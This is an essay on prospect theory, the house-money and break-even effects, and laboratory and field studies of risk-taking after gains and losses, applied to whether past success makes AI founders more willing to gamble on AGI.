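# Prior success, reference points and the willingness of AI founders to gamble on AGI

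## Reference points, prior gains and the question about AI founders

People facing a risky choice tend to judge the possible outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, the outcome they treat as zero, and pay less attention to the total wealth or welfare each outcome would leave them with. Moving the reference point can change what a person chooses even when the options stay the same, and so can money the person has recently won. Psychologists and economists have studied both effects for decades, mostly with small gambles. The effects may also matter for people who run companies trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI able to do most intellectual work at least as well as people. A founder who has already succeeded decides whether to gamble on AGI after large gains, and the possible outcomes extend well beyond the company.

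Suppose an AI founder must decide whether the company should press on towards AGI or hold back. Pressing on may bring great wealth and medical progress, but it may also end in a catastrophe that kills everyone. If the founder's reference point is life as it is now, holding back loses nothing and pressing on puts something good at risk. If the reference point is instead that everyone alive today will die of aging unless medicine changes, holding back looks like a slow loss, and a catastrophe mostly brings forward deaths that were coming anyway. If the founder expects a rival to get there first, holding back gives up the company's lead and the world still faces the danger.

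These descriptions differ partly in wording and partly in what they claim about the world, such as whether a rival is close or whether AGI would cure aging. Much of the difficulty in explaining a founder's boldness comes from telling these two kinds of difference apart.

### The value function

Prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky first published in 1979, is the best-known account of how baselines enter a choice. In the older theory of expected utility, a person attaches a value to each final state of wealth, multiplies it by its probability and adds up the results. Prospect theory replaces final wealth with gains and losses, and replaces the probabilities with "decision weights" that bend them somewhat. Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, gave the value of a gain or loss this form:

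v(x) = x^a, if x is zero or more

v(x) = −L(−x)^a, if x is less than zero

Here x is the amount gained or lost, counted from the reference point, and v(x) is how good or bad that amount seems to the person. The exponent a sets how quickly the curve flattens, and L sets how much heavier a loss weighs than a gain of the same size. Their median estimates were a = 0.88 and L = 2.25. (They allowed a separate exponent for losses, but its median was also 0.88.)

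An exponent below 1 produces diminishing sensitivity, where a change matters less the further it lies from the reference point, so winning $200 is worth only about 1.84 times as much as winning $100. A value of L above 1 produces loss aversion, where a loss weighs more than an equal gain. Given both values, losing $100 is about as bad as winning $251 is good.

The estimates come from 25 graduate students at Berkeley and Stanford, who were each paid a flat $25 to spend three one-hour sessions choosing between gambles and sure amounts on a computer. To accept an even chance of losing $25, the median student wanted the other outcome to be a $61 win. For a possible loss of $100, the median student wanted a $202 win. Another pair of problems shows how much the reference point matters. In the first, the students compared an even chance of losing $20 or winning $50 with an even chance of losing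 $50 or winning some larger sum. The median student wanted that sum to be $112, so it took $62 of extra winnings to make up for $30 of extra loss. In the second, Tversky and Kahneman added $70 to the fixed outcomes, so that nobody could lose anything, and $29 of extra winnings was enough to make up for getting $30 less in the worse outcome.

The sample was only 25 students, but the size of the effect has held up fairly well. Brown, Imai and colleagues (2024), in *Meta-analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss Aversion*, pooled 607 estimates of L from 150 articles. They found a mean of 1.955, with a 95 percent chance that the true value lies between 1.82 and 2.10, so "about double" is a safer figure than 2.25.

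Diminishing sensitivity makes people cautious about likely gains and risk-seeking about likely losses, a pattern called the reflection effect. The second $100 gained adds less than the first, so a sure gain looks attractive. On the fitted curves, a certain $100 is as good as a 71 percent chance of $200. The second $100 lost also hurts less than the first, which makes a gamble that might avoid the loss altogether look attractive. On the same curves, a certain loss of $100 is as bad as a 64 percent chance of losing $200. When the chance of the larger outcome was at least one half, all 25 students were mostly cautious with gains and mostly risk-seeking with losses.

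Small probabilities reverse the pattern, because people give them too much weight. The median student valued a 1 percent chance of $200 at $10, five times its average payoff. This matters for start-ups, because many offer a small chance of a very large win and a large chance of a limited loss. The same overweighting makes people too wary of unlikely disasters, so a founder who thinks an AI catastrophe is improbable would be expected to fear it more than the odds warrant. That prediction is weak, because Tversky and Kahneman also observed that people sometimes neglect very small probabilities entirely.

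The formula's predictions depend on which baseline the founder uses. If life as it is now counts as zero, a catastrophe is a loss, loss aversion roughly doubles its weight, and the founder should lean towards holding back. "Death as the baseline" is ambiguous. It could mean that the founder treats a very long life as normal, so that dying of old age is a near-certain loss, and the reflection effect then favors the gamble. It could also mean that death counts as zero and every further year of life is a gain. Holding back then gives a sure gain of some decades, while pressing on gives a chance of a far larger gain, and the curve favors caution unless the prize is large enough. A founder who presses on in that case may simply have a high estimate of the prize. A rival's victory can enter in the same two ways, as a loss from the company's current lead or as the bad starting point from which any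 other result is an improvement.

### What the theory predicts after a win

Prospect theory originally described single gambles, not the choices of a person who has just won something. Barberis, Huang and Santos (2001) point out in *Prospect Theory and Asset Prices* that its consequences for a series of gambles depend on whether people merge the results. A mental account is a set of outcomes that a person evaluates together, and apart from the rest of their wealth. For example, a gambler may keep the evening's winnings in one account and the rent money in another.

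Suppose someone has won $100 and can now bet $100 at even odds. If the win is already part of their baseline, they see the bet as a gain or a loss of $100. The loss weighs more than the gain, so they decline, as they would have before winning.

Suppose instead that the person still counts from the old baseline and merges the two results. Declining keeps a gain of $100, which the 1992 formula values at 57.5. Betting gives an even chance of $200 or nothing, which is worth 53.0 if each outcome gets its plain probability, so the person declines again. Someone who has just lost $100 and merges in the same way must choose between a certain loss valued at −129.5 and a gamble valued at −119.1, and takes the bet. In its plain form, with merging, prospect theory therefore predicts caution after a gain and risk-taking after a loss. Economists have used that reasoning to explain why investors tend to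 sell winning shares too early and hold losing ones too long.

The house-money effect is the opposite tendency, a greater willingness to take risks after a gain that was itself won by taking a risk. Richard Thaler and Eric Johnson reported it in 1990 in *Gambling with the House Money and Trying to Break Even*. They also described the break-even effect, in which people who have lost are especially attracted to gambles that could cancel the loss. In *Closing a mental account*, Merkle, Müller-Dethard and Weber (2020) present both predictions about winners and cite studies supporting each.

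To account for the house-money effect, Barberis and colleagues had to extend the theory so that an investor's earlier gains cushion later losses. Suppose a shareholding is worth $100, the investor remembers it at $90, and it falls to $80. If losses count double, the $20 fall would count as 40 without an earlier gain. With the gain, the first $10 of the fall counts at face value and only the second $10 counts double, so the total is 30. In the model, earlier losses make each new loss more painful than usual.

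The two predictions are closer than they first look, because a winner who merges results still refuses a fair bet but is easier to tempt than before. Someone at zero needs a chance to win about $251 to risk $100 at even odds. Someone with $100 of winnings not yet absorbed into their reference point needs only about $120, since a loss would just take them back to the start. The value function alone can therefore make a person less reluctant to gamble after a win, but at even odds it never makes them favor a fair bet. The claim that success breeds risk-taking also requires assumptions about which mental account the winnings sit in and how long they stay there.

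Most of a founder's fortune may be a paper gain, which is still tied up in the venture, rather than a realized gain, which has been paid out. Merkle and colleagues argue that a payout closes the mental account, so people treat the money as their own, their baseline rises, and they no longer have a cushion against losses. By that argument, a founder who keeps shares in a fast-rising company should be more willing to take risks than one who sold the same stake last year. It also matters how quickly a paper gain becomes part of the baseline. Barberis and colleagues model investors whose memory of past results fades by half in about three years or in six and a half, but they chose these values for the model, and nobody has measured the figure for founders. Winnings also differ from a windfall, which is money received without work or risk, so a founder and an heir may treat the same sum quite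 differently.

### Money, company and life

A founder who bets on AGI risks several things at once, and earlier gains do not protect them all equally. If the house-money effect applies to any of these, it should apply to the founder's money, because a person with billions can lose a great deal and still be ahead of where they began. Diminishing sensitivity complicates the upside. Another billion adds little for a founder who measures gains from their first salary, but it adds more for one whose reference point has risen with each success, since they count the next billion from that higher point.

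The company is a different kind of stake because, if it failed, the founder would lose control, reputation and years of work, and money from an earlier sale would not fully make up for that. Employees and investors would lose too. The company is also the stake where a rival's victory would most directly feel like a loss.

A founder who gambles on AGI may also be risking lives, including their own. Merkle and colleagues derive from their model that people with a paper gain will avoid bets that could lose more than that gain. A catastrophe that kills everyone would exceed any such gain. Past winnings might therefore make a founder more willing to risk capital but no more willing to risk human survival. Most of the people who would die also have no share in the winnings and have not placed a bet. Anyone who argues that success makes founders gamble with lives has to show that boldness about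 money extends to stakes other than money.

A changed baseline is the more plausible psychological explanation for that third stake, because it does not require the founder to have won anything. A founder who regards death from aging as the default can see AGI as risky surgery for a fatal condition, as the philosopher Nick Bostrom does in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). But accepting such surgery is often sensible, so the comparison is not always a sign of distorted judgment.

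### Three explanations for a bold founder

Suppose a founder with a string of successes keeps pursuing AGI at odds that most people would refuse. One explanation is that success changed the founder's attitude to risk. They now accept a gamble they would once have refused, even though their beliefs about the odds and their view of what the outcomes are worth are the same. They may be treating past winnings as a cushion, or their reference point may have moved. In either case, the choice should depend on things that a careful calculation would ignore. It should shift when someone describes the same outcomes as losses instead of gains, and if the founder's boldness rests on past winnings, it should fade once those have been paid out and absorbed.

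Another possibility is that the founder has reasoned soundly from different facts or values. Bostrom argues that not building the technology is also risky, since people would go on dying and other dangers would remain. Someone who accepts this can tolerate more AI risk without having become any fonder of risk. The acceptable risk also depends heavily on the assumptions in models by the economist Charles Jones, in which a society weighs the extra consumption that AI might bring against the chance of extinction. A 1-in-3 chance of extinction can be acceptable if each doubling of consumption is worth the same amount, but the acceptable chance is much lower if satisfaction levels off as people grow rich. Medical progress matters too. SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford University, quotes Jones as finding that halving mortality raises the acceptable risk from 4 percent to 25 percent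 or more.

On this account, the founder would have made the same choice before succeeding, given the same information and resources. Success can still change behavior by teaching founders something about their own ability or by making them able to afford a failure. Greater wealth is a poor explanation for boldness after small wins. Barberis and colleagues note that a utility curve bent enough to make people less cautious after winning $20, whatever their wealth, implies absurd choices about large gambles. Wealth explains boldness much better when someone's fortune has grown a thousandfold. A founder who is calculating will change course with the evidence, and so would slow down after coming to believe that AGI would do nothing for aging. What the founder says is weaker evidence of calculation, since a person who already wants to press on can pick whichever baseline justifies it.

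The remaining explanation is a selection effect, in which the founder was bold all along. If 100 of 1,000 founders stake everything on a long shot with a 1-in-50 chance, about two of them will end up running enormous companies and the other 98 will fail, while the 900 cautious founders run firms of ordinary size. The founders of the largest companies will then all be gamblers, even though success didn't change their appetite for risk. If this explanation is right, a founder should be equally willing to take risks before and after succeeding, and decisions made early on, with little to lose and no wealth to fall back on, should already look reckless.

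Selection requires boldness to be a fairly stable trait, at least for gambles of the relevant kind. The 1992 experiment gives only limited support for that. Students who were more cautious than others about likely gains tended to be somewhat more risk-seeking about likely losses, and their caution about likely gains had almost no connection with how they treated unlikely losses. Tversky and Kahneman concluded that there was no general trait of risk aversion or risk-seeking. But their measurements were noisy. When students faced the same gambles again in a later session, the correlation between their answers averaged only 0.55. The experiment could easily have missed a more specific trait, such as a liking for long shots with one's own company.

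The explanations can all be true of one founder, who may have started out bold, grown bolder with each win, and also have good reasons to gamble. Comparing famous founders with the general public cannot separate these explanations, because the two groups differ in temperament, beliefs and past luck. Researchers would need to observe the same person facing a similar gamble before and after a win, or study a setting in which chance alone decides who wins. Laboratory experiments can create such a setting, but only for small sums.

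## Laboratory experiments on risk-taking after a gain

Experimenters can let a die or a coin decide who wins, so winners are no bolder by nature than people who placed the same bet and lost. They can also announce the odds, so winners learn nothing useful from winning. If winners then take more risk than losers, a change in risk attitude is a better explanation than selection or sound calculation. The drawbacks are that the stakes are small and the money usually comes from the experimenter.

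### Combining an old win with a new bet

People who have just won have to combine the win with the next bet before they can judge the bet. In *Gambling with the House Money and Trying to Break Even*, Thaler and Johnson proposed a rule for this step, which psychologists call editing. Under their rule, people subtract a new loss from their earlier winnings, so it counts only as a smaller gain until the winnings run out. They count a new gain separately, starting from zero. Both parts of the rule make the bet look better. Two separate gains of $100 are worth more to people than one gain of $200, because the value curve flattens as gains grow, and a loss that comes out of winnings doesn't get the extra weight that losses usually carry.

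The gambler from the previous section has won $100 and can now bet $50 at even odds. Under the 1992 formula, stopping is worth 57.5. If the gambler wins, the old $100 and the new $50 are valued separately, at 57.5 and 31.3, for a total of 88.8. If the gambler loses, the remaining $50 is worth 31.3. The average is 60.0, so the gambler bets. Someone who merged everything into one total would value the same bet at 56.7 and stop. The editing rule therefore predicts that winners accept some fair bets, which prospect theory in its plain form does not. At a stake of $100, betting and stopping are worth the same, and a larger stake would put the gambler's own money at risk.

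Thaler and Johnson's experiments with real money supported the prediction that people take more risk after a gain, but did not test whether people follow the editing rule proposed to explain it. In a later study, 380 male students at a Chinese military medical university answered questions about betting ¥100 they had just won. About half took the bet under the ordinary wording. Most declined when the wording spelled out the editing rule, although this should have preserved the effect if the rule were its cause.

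Follow-up questions suggested a simpler mechanism. Of 40 postgraduates who imagined losing the second bet, 35 expected to be unhappy, and 32 thought of the result as losing the ¥100 they had won rather than as ending up with no gain. Losing winnings apparently still feels like a loss, though a milder one. Other students rated their displeasure at losing ¥100 of winnings at 2.3 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.3 for losing ¥100 of their allowance.

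In another version, the students all imagined having ¥100 of winnings and ¥100 of allowance, and having to spend ¥100 on a birthday present for their mother. When the present came out of the allowance, 46 percent said they would bet the remaining ¥100, compared with 32 percent when it came out of the winnings. They had ¥100 left in both cases, so sound calculation cannot explain the difference. These were questionnaire answers, though, and imagined losses may hurt less than real ones.

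Risk-taking after a gain also depends on how the task is presented. In *How Do Prior Outcomes Affect Risk Attitude?*, Weber and Zuchel (2005) found that people took more risk after a gain when a decision problem was presented as a betting game, but more risk after a loss when the same problem was presented as a portfolio of investments. The second pattern is called escalation of commitment. A common explanation is that people put more into a failing project to justify having chosen it, but in the working-paper version, Weber and Zuchel (2003) reported that this need for self-justification did not appear to drive their result.

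The reversal makes it harder to predict what a founder will do. Founders who see their careers as a series of bets should take more risk after a win, while those who see them as a portfolio should do so after a setback. Nobody has tested which format is closer to how founders see their decisions.

### The cushion model

Merkle and colleagues use a model that keeps the idea of a milder loss and drops the curved value function. They adapted it from the model by Barberis and colleagues, in which earlier gains cushion later losses. Let Z be the earlier gain that is still in the mental account, and let X be the result of the new bet. The value of the result is then

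v(X) = X, if X is −Z or more

v(X) = −Z + L(X + Z), if X is less than −Z

Gains and losses up to Z are counted at their actual size. Any part of a loss beyond Z is multiplied by L. When Z is zero, the formula reduces to ordinary loss aversion.

Suppose L is 2.25 and a bet offers an even chance of winning 15 or losing 10. Without a cushion, the possible win contributes 7.5 and the possible loss takes away 11.25, so the bet is worth −3.75 and the person declines. With a cushion of 10 or more, the possible loss takes away only 5, so the bet is worth +2.5 and the person accepts.

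If the stakes are ten times larger, the person may win 150 or lose 100. With a cushion of 30, the first 30 of the loss counts at face value and the other 70 counts 2.25 times, for a total of 187.5. The bet is then worth −18.75, so the winner refuses it, despite being willing to risk 10.

At these odds, a cushion above 60 makes the larger bet attractive, even though a loss would still take some of the person's own money. But if people can choose how much to bet, a bet is worth most when the stake equals the cushion. With a cushion of 30, a stake of 30 is worth 7.5 and a stake of 50 is worth nothing. The model therefore predicts that winners will risk all their winnings and none of their own money.

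### Paper gains and realized gains

Paying out a gain should close the mental account, so that the gain no longer cushions later losses. For losses, Imas (2016), in *The Realization Effect*, found that people took less risk after a realized loss, when the money had changed hands, and more risk after a paper loss.

Merkle and colleagues repeated his experiment with 203 students in Mannheim and also studied risk-taking after gains. Each student received an envelope containing €8 and could stake up to €2 in each of four rounds. In every round, the computer gave each student a lucky number and the experimenter rolled a die at the front of the room. If the numbers matched, the student received seven times the stake; otherwise, the student lost it. Each euro staked returned about €1.17 on average.

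After the third round, one group settled up. Losers handed back money from their envelopes, and winners received cash. The other group saw the same information on the screen but did not settle up before both groups played the last round.

After three rounds of Merkle and colleagues' experiment, 71 students were ahead. Those with a paper gain then raised their average stake by 13 cents, while those with a realized gain cut theirs by 9 cents. This 22-cent gap would be fairly unlikely to arise by chance (p = 0.03). The corresponding gap in Imas's data was 55 US cents, though only 24 participants were ahead. The evidence for losses was weaker than in Imas's study, with a gap of 16 cents compared with his 38, and the smaller gap could easily have arisen by chance (p = 0.12).

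The amounts staked fit the cushion model but are only weak evidence for it. Twelve students were ahead by €2 or less, so a large stake could have cost them more than they had won. Eleven of them staked no more than their winnings. But most students staked less than €1 anyway, so some of the eleven probably stayed within their winnings without thinking about it.

A bigger limitation of this experiment is that it is poor evidence that a win makes people bolder than they were at the start. Students with a paper gain staked an average of 94 cents in the first round, before anyone had won anything, then 73 cents in the second, 71 in the third and 84 in the last, so the final rise made up only part of the fall. The nine participants with paper gains in Imas's data did go from 81 cents to $1.22, but that sample is too small to settle the question. The experiment is still good evidence that a payout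 makes winners more cautious than they would otherwise be.

It is also unclear what counts as a payout. In an online version of the experiment, participants closed their account by typing the word "closed". Merkle and colleagues replicated that version, but the effect became fragile under modest design changes and depended on how the instructions related the last round to the earlier ones. Outside the laboratory, Flepp, Meier and Franck (2021), in *The effect of paper outcomes versus realized outcomes on subsequent risk-taking*, found that slot-machine players took more risk after both paper gains and paper losses within a casino visit.

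### Long shots and safer gambles

The die game was positively skewed, with a small chance of a very large win and a large chance of a limited loss. To test whether the skew mattered, Merkle and colleagues changed the odds for new groups of students and adjusted the prizes to keep the average return about the same. In a symmetric game, 95 students had an even chance of getting back 2.33 times their stake. In a negatively skewed game, 209 students had a 5-in-6 chance of getting back 1.4 times their stake and a 1-in-6 chance of losing it.

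Neither game produced a reliable difference between paper and realized gains. In the negatively skewed game, the average stake after a gain did not change in either group.

The cushion model explains why the effect should be weaker in these games. With L at 2.25, each euro lost within the cushion counts as 1 instead of 2.25, a reduction of 1.25. Multiplied by the chance of losing, this reduction is 1.04 per euro staked in the die game, 0.63 in the symmetric game and 0.21 in the negatively skewed game. Winners of the die game also had larger cushions, since a single win brought a profit of six times the stake, compared with 1.33 times in the symmetric game and 0.4 times in the negatively skewed game.

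In *Dynamic risk preferences under realized and paper outcomes*, Nielsen (2019) ran a different experiment in which participants tended to choose negatively skewed gambles. She too found little difference between paper and realized results, but her participants took more risk after a gain and less after a loss. A cushion cannot easily explain this, because a payout should have removed the cushion. Nielsen calls the pattern a reinforcement effect, since people do more of what has paid off and less of what has not.

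Reinforcement from a win could affect risk-taking for much longer than a cushion of winnings does. Angerer, Dutcher and colleagues (2021), in *The Formation of Risk Preferences through Small-Scale Events*, studied 743 children aged 7 to 11 who had chosen to play a lottery with an even chance of winning. Ten months later, the children decided how many tokens to put into another gamble, which would double or lose them with equal probability. They had not known a second game was coming. Children who had won the first time took significantly more risk than those who had lost. The same was true of 136 children aged 11 to 15 whose two lotteries were 37 months apart.

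Both lotteries had simple, known odds, so the result of the first gave the children no reason to revise their estimate of their chances in the second. Memory doesn't seem to explain the difference either. Children who had lost were more likely to misremember the result as a win than winners were to misremember it as a loss, but in the main experiment the remembered result had no effect beyond that of the actual result.

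Of the experiments described here, these come closest to showing that a lucky win can change someone's attitude to risk for years. But they compare winners with losers, so the difference could come from losers becoming timid as much as from winners becoming bold. The participants were also at an age when attitudes to risk are still forming, whereas founders usually have their first large success as adults.

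### Windfalls and winnings

Participants in most of these games bet with a windfall, money the experimenter had just given them. Thaler and Johnson did not distinguish windfalls from winnings, and many later researchers have used "house money" for both.

On a separate measure, the students who played the die game had an average L of 2.13. If they had regarded the €8 as their own, the cushion model predicts that they would have staked nothing in the first round, since a euro on the lucky number would have been worth about −0.78 to them. They staked between 71 and 98 cents on average, depending on the group. They may have given too much weight to the 1-in-6 chance of a large win, or they may have already treated the €8 as a cushion before the first roll.

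An experiment at Kiel University in Germany separated windfalls from winnings. Each of the 241 students, all from economics courses, had €8 and could buy up to ten lottery tickets in each of two rounds. A ticket cost 40 cents and had an even chance of paying €1, so the buyer either gained 60 cents or lost 40. This is the same 15-to-10 ratio of gain to loss as in the worked example. With L at 2.25, a student who thinks of the €8 as their own money should buy no tickets in the first round, and one who thinks of it as a cushion should buy all ten.

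The groups differed in how they got the €8. Sixty students received it on the spot, and in the first round 17 of them bought all ten tickets and everyone bought at least one. Another 58 earned it by filling in questionnaires for about half an hour, and only 5 of them bought all ten tickets, while 9 bought none. Another 64 received the money a week before playing, without learning the details of the game, and their average purchases fell between those of the other two groups. Most students bought some tickets but fewer than ten, so the model is too crude, but the source of the money shifted behavior in the direction it predicts.

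The students' explanations are consistent with this result. Ten of those who had received the money on the spot said it had not felt like gambling with their own money, compared with one of those who had worked for it.

Winning in the first round had no clear effect in any of these three groups. Winners bought about as many tickets in the second round as they had in the first. The remaining 59 students had chosen their tickets a week ahead and could revise the choice on the day. They became more cautious after the first round whether they had won or lost, so the change is hard to attribute to winning.

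The students did respond to the first result. Their purchases changed more between rounds than those of 33 other students, who chose for the second round without knowing the result of the first. But some winners bought more and others bought fewer, and these changes roughly canceled out, which produced the null result on average. Some may have expected their luck to continue, while others expected it to turn. Both expectations would have been mistaken, since a coin toss decided each round. A founder who becomes more confident after a success may also be wrongly expecting luck to continue, but may instead have learned something about their own ability.

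Winnings may have had no effect because the odds were even. Merkle and colleagues also found no effect of paper gains at even odds. A less likely explanation is that the €8 had already made the students as willing to take risks as they were going to get. This is plausible for the students who received the money on the spot, but much less so for those who earned it, who started out cautious and still did not take more risk after a win. If winnings do raise risk-taking, they seem to do so mainly in gambles with a small chance of winning or over more rounds.

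Giving subjects money to gamble with also poses a more general problem for prospect theory. *Cumulative Prospect Theory in the Laboratory* describes experiments in which undergraduates and MBA students faced real losses. Most subtracted a loss from their starting money and judged the net payment, so they hardly saw it as a loss. Prospect theory described behavior better when the students had earned the starting money, but a rival theory without reference points still gave the best single description of the data.

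### The pooled evidence

A 2025 meta-analysis of 36 articles on how people treat unexpected or unearned money found an average effect of g = 0.37 for outcomes measured on a scale, such as the amount someone spent or staked. Here g is the difference between two groups' averages, divided by the typical spread among individuals. If results follow a bell curve, an effect of this size means that the average person with easy money spends or risks more than about 64 percent of people without it.

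The effect was smaller in realistic settings. It averaged 0.51 in questionnaire studies, 0.43 in laboratory experiments and 0.17 in field experiments, where it could have been due to chance. It was 0.50 among students and 0.14 among the general public. It also fell from 0.64 in studies published before 2009 to 0.18 in those published after 2020.

Publication bias probably accounts for part of the average effect. Small studies tended to report larger effects, as we would expect if small studies with weak results had gone unpublished. Two corrections for this bias reduced the average to about 0.07, and neither could rule out an effect of zero, though another test suggested some real effect. According to the analysis, the true effect in a new setting could plausibly lie anywhere from −0.61 to 1.35. Circumstances therefore clearly matter a great deal, and in some settings a windfall may make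 people more careful.

Studies with a yes-or-no choice gave more consistent results. With two extreme values removed, people with easy money were about 1.3 times as likely as others to pick the risky or expensive option. In laboratory experiments, they were only 1.14 times as likely.

These averages are a poor guide to how success affects people. They combine extra spending with extra risk-taking, so a student who spends a tuition refund counts alongside a gambler who bets again. The analysis found no significant difference between spending and risk-taking, but it did not separate windfalls from winnings. It also included only studies that compared separate groups, so it left out experiments that follow the same people before and after a win. In the Kiel experiment, windfalls raised risk-taking but winnings had no clear effect. If that pattern is common, the pooled average overstates the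 effect of winnings.

### Which conditions a founder's fortune meets

A founder's fortune meets two of the conditions under which the laboratory effect is strongest: much of it is usually in unsold shares, and it came from a venture that had a small chance of an enormous payoff. Suppose a founder invested $1 million and now holds shares worth $1 billion. If the whole gain is still in the mental account, the cushion is $999 million, and under the model the founder could stake almost everything on another long shot with decent odds. Selling shares should shrink the cushion. Whether a stock-market listing or a new valuation would do the same is unknown, since even showing the word "closed" on a screen does not reliably close a mental account in the laboratory.

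However, founders usually feel that they earned their money, which should make them more careful with it. The Kiel students were more careful with €8 after earning it through half an hour of questionnaires, and a founder may have spent ten years building a company. The willingness to gamble with a gain should also fade with time, because students who had held the money for a week bought fewer tickets than those who had just received it. If people are more careful with money they feel they earned, founders who attribute their success to luck should gamble more freely with the proceeds than those who attribute it to hard work. But the second group seems more likely to be overconfident, and the two tendencies could easily cancel out. No experiment has tested this with founders.

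The shape of the next gamble also matters. An AGI company may still be a long shot as a business, and past winnings could plausibly make a founder more willing to risk capital on it. The risk to human survival is often negatively skewed instead. A founder who puts the chance of catastrophe at 10 percent, for example, faces a gamble that will probably turn out well but could go terribly wrong. Neither Merkle and colleagues nor Nielsen found that unpaid gains made people noticeably more willing to take such gambles than paid-out gains did.

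Reinforcement is a more plausible explanation of how past success could make a founder more willing to risk catastrophe, because Nielsen's participants took more risk after gains even when the gambles were negatively skewed. A founder who has repeatedly ignored warnings and done well each time may have learned to ignore the next one. However, the laboratory evidence for such learning comes from small lotteries, and the only evidence that it lasts for years comes from children.

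## How bettors, traders and game-show contestants behave after winning or losing

Outside the laboratory, people gamble and trade with sums they care about, but researchers usually can't tell what those people believed about the odds. Some television game shows are an exception, because the prizes are large and everyone can see the odds.

### A game show with known odds

In *Deal or No Deal*, a contestant picks one of 26 closed briefcases and owns whatever sum is inside. She then opens the others in stages, ruling out the sums they contain. After each stage, a "banker" offers her a guaranteed amount for her case, and the game ends if she accepts. The first offers are usually below 10 percent of the average remaining prize, while later ones approach 100 percent. Chance alone decides which prizes disappear, so a lucky contestant learns nothing about her skill.

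Post, van den Assem and colleagues (2008), in *Deal or No Deal?*, studied 151 contestants in the Netherlands, Germany and the United States, where the prizes averaged roughly €400,000, €25,000 and €100,000. They counted a contestant as a loser in a given round if her average remaining prize would be in the bottom third even after a lucky next pick, and as a winner if it would be in the top third even after an unlucky one. In all three countries, contestants accepted offers least often after bad luck:

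| Share of offers accepted | Losers | Neutral | Winners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | 14% | 31% | 25% |
| Germany | 3% | 17% | 13% |
| United States | 8% | 18% | 14% |

Across the three countries, losers accepted 23 of 301 offers, neutral contestants 60 of 288 and winners 49 of 301. Losers accepted far less often than neutral contestants, even though the banker offered losers a higher share of the average prize. The gap between winners and neutral contestants is less than 5 percentage points and could plausibly be chance.

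These percentages don't account for the exact gamble each contestant faced, so Post and colleagues also fitted a utility curve to each group's choices. In these estimates, Dutch and German winners were somewhat less cautious than neutral contestants, but American winners were more cautious on many gambles. For example, an even chance of €100,000 or nothing was worth about €43,000 to neutral American contestants and only about €32,000 to winners.

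Winners also play for larger sums than losers. If people are more cautious when more money is at stake, this could hide part of a house-money effect. To check, Post and colleagues had 80 students play through the Dutch episodes in a classroom, half of them for an average prize of about €40 and half for about €400. Both groups stopped at the same point on average, so the larger stakes probably hide little of the effect. In the €40 version, students accepted 3 percent of offers after bad luck, 19 percent after good luck and 21 percent in the neutral group. The break-even effect was as clear as on television, but there was almost no house-money effect.

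The most extreme loser was a Dutch contestant named Frank. In the seventh round he opened the case containing €500,000, and the average of his remaining prizes fell from about €102,000 to €2,500. Two rounds later he turned down a guaranteed €6,000 for an even chance of €10 or €10,000, and won €10. A German contestant, Susanne, had only the €100,000 and €150,000 prizes left when the banker offered her €125,000. She refused and won €150,000.

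Post and colleagues explain such choices with a reference point that adjusts slowly. Their example is a gamble with an even chance of paying €25,000 or €75,000, which pays €50,000 on average. Under the 1992 version of prospect theory, someone whose reference point is €50,000 would sell this gamble for about €44,200. Someone who had hoped for much more and whose reference point is still €75,000 would see only losses and refuse anything below about €52,300. A winner whose reference point is still €25,000 would see only gains and sell for about €47,700.

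The theory explains why Frank turned down an offer higher than the average payoff of his gamble. It explains Susanne's choice less well, because a winner whose reference point adjusts slowly should be less cautious than usual but still accept a fair offer. With this version of the theory, Post and colleagues correctly predicted 85 percent of the Dutch decisions, compared with 76 percent for expected utility. Most of the show's evidence that luck changes attitudes to risk comes from the losers.

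### Traders in the morning and afternoon

Coval and Shumway (2005), in *Do Behavioral Biases Affect Prices?*, found that futures traders at the Chicago Board of Trade who had lost money in the morning regularly took above-average risk in the afternoon, even though the morning's result has little bearing on the merits of an afternoon trade. They also bought contracts at higher prices and sold them at lower prices than had prevailed before. Accepting worse prices to take on risk could make sense for traders with better information, but other traders appear to have recognized that these traders had none, so the break-even effect explains their behavior better than sound calculation does.

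Traders in Taiwan showed the opposite pattern, taking above-average risk in the afternoon after morning gains. Liu and colleagues (2010) found this in *Prior Consequences and Subsequent Risk Taking*, a study of the market for options on Taiwan's main stock index. The pattern held for all three types of account belonging to market makers, who stand ready to buy from and sell to everyone else, and for other kinds of trader.

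Liu and colleagues point out that prospect theory can predict either result, depending on the expected return, the length of the trading period and how sharply the value function curves. A calculation with the 1992 formula shows how much the expected return matters. Suppose traders judge the day's total result and can stake any amount at an even chance of winning. If a win pays the amount staked, the formula gives the familiar pattern, in which a trader who is $100 ahead does best to stop and one who is $100 behind does best to stake about $100.

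Suppose a win earns a profit of 1.5 times the stake. The trader who is ahead does best by staking about $92, which risks most of the morning's profit but none of the trader's own money. The trader who is behind does best by staking about $71, slightly more than the $67 needed for a win to cancel the loss. So the same value function predicts more risk-taking after a loss if the odds are fair, but after a gain if they are favorable.

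This makes both findings compatible with prospect theory, but it doesn't explain why the two markets differed. Both groups included professionals who presumably expected to make money, and both studies compared mornings with afternoons. Either finding is also weak support for the theory, because the opposite finding would have fitted it too.

### Finnish horse-race bettors

In *How Do Prior Gains and Losses Affect Subsequent Risk Taking?*, Suhonen and Saastamoinen (2018) followed more than 5,000 bettors through a single race meeting, using records of every online bet each customer placed with Finland's monopoly operator for horse-race betting. Bettors placed riskier bets when they were ahead, mostly with money they had won that day. They took less risk when they were behind. They still tried to break even, but with safer bets than would be expected from gamblers chasing losses.

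Winners raised their bets but did not stake more than they were ahead, as the cushion model predicts. A press release from the University of Eastern Finland agrees with the paper on this, but it could give the impression that winners became careful too, because it emphasizes that bettors tried to avoid losses when betting money they had already won.

The average effect combines different responses from newer and longer-standing customers. *Does betting experience matter in sequential risk taking in horse race wagering?* (Saastamoinen and Suhonen, 2018) analyzed the same meeting, ten races at the Vermo track on August 1, 2012. The 5,217 bettors staked an average of about €37 that day and lost about a quarter of it.

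Both studies measure risk by the variance of a bet, which describes how widely its possible results are spread. Variance rises with the size of the bet and with the odds. At fair odds, for example, a €10 bet on a horse that returns ten times the stake has nine times the variance of a €10 bet on a horse that returns twice the stake.

Saastamoinen and Suhonen divided the bettors into two equal groups by how long ago they had opened their online accounts. They compared each person's bets with that person's other bets on the same day, so the result cannot be due to some bettors being naturally bolder than others. When newer customers were ahead, the variance of their bets was about 31 percent higher than when they were level, equivalent to staking about 14 percent more at the same odds. Among older customers the increase was about 7 percent, which could easily be chance.

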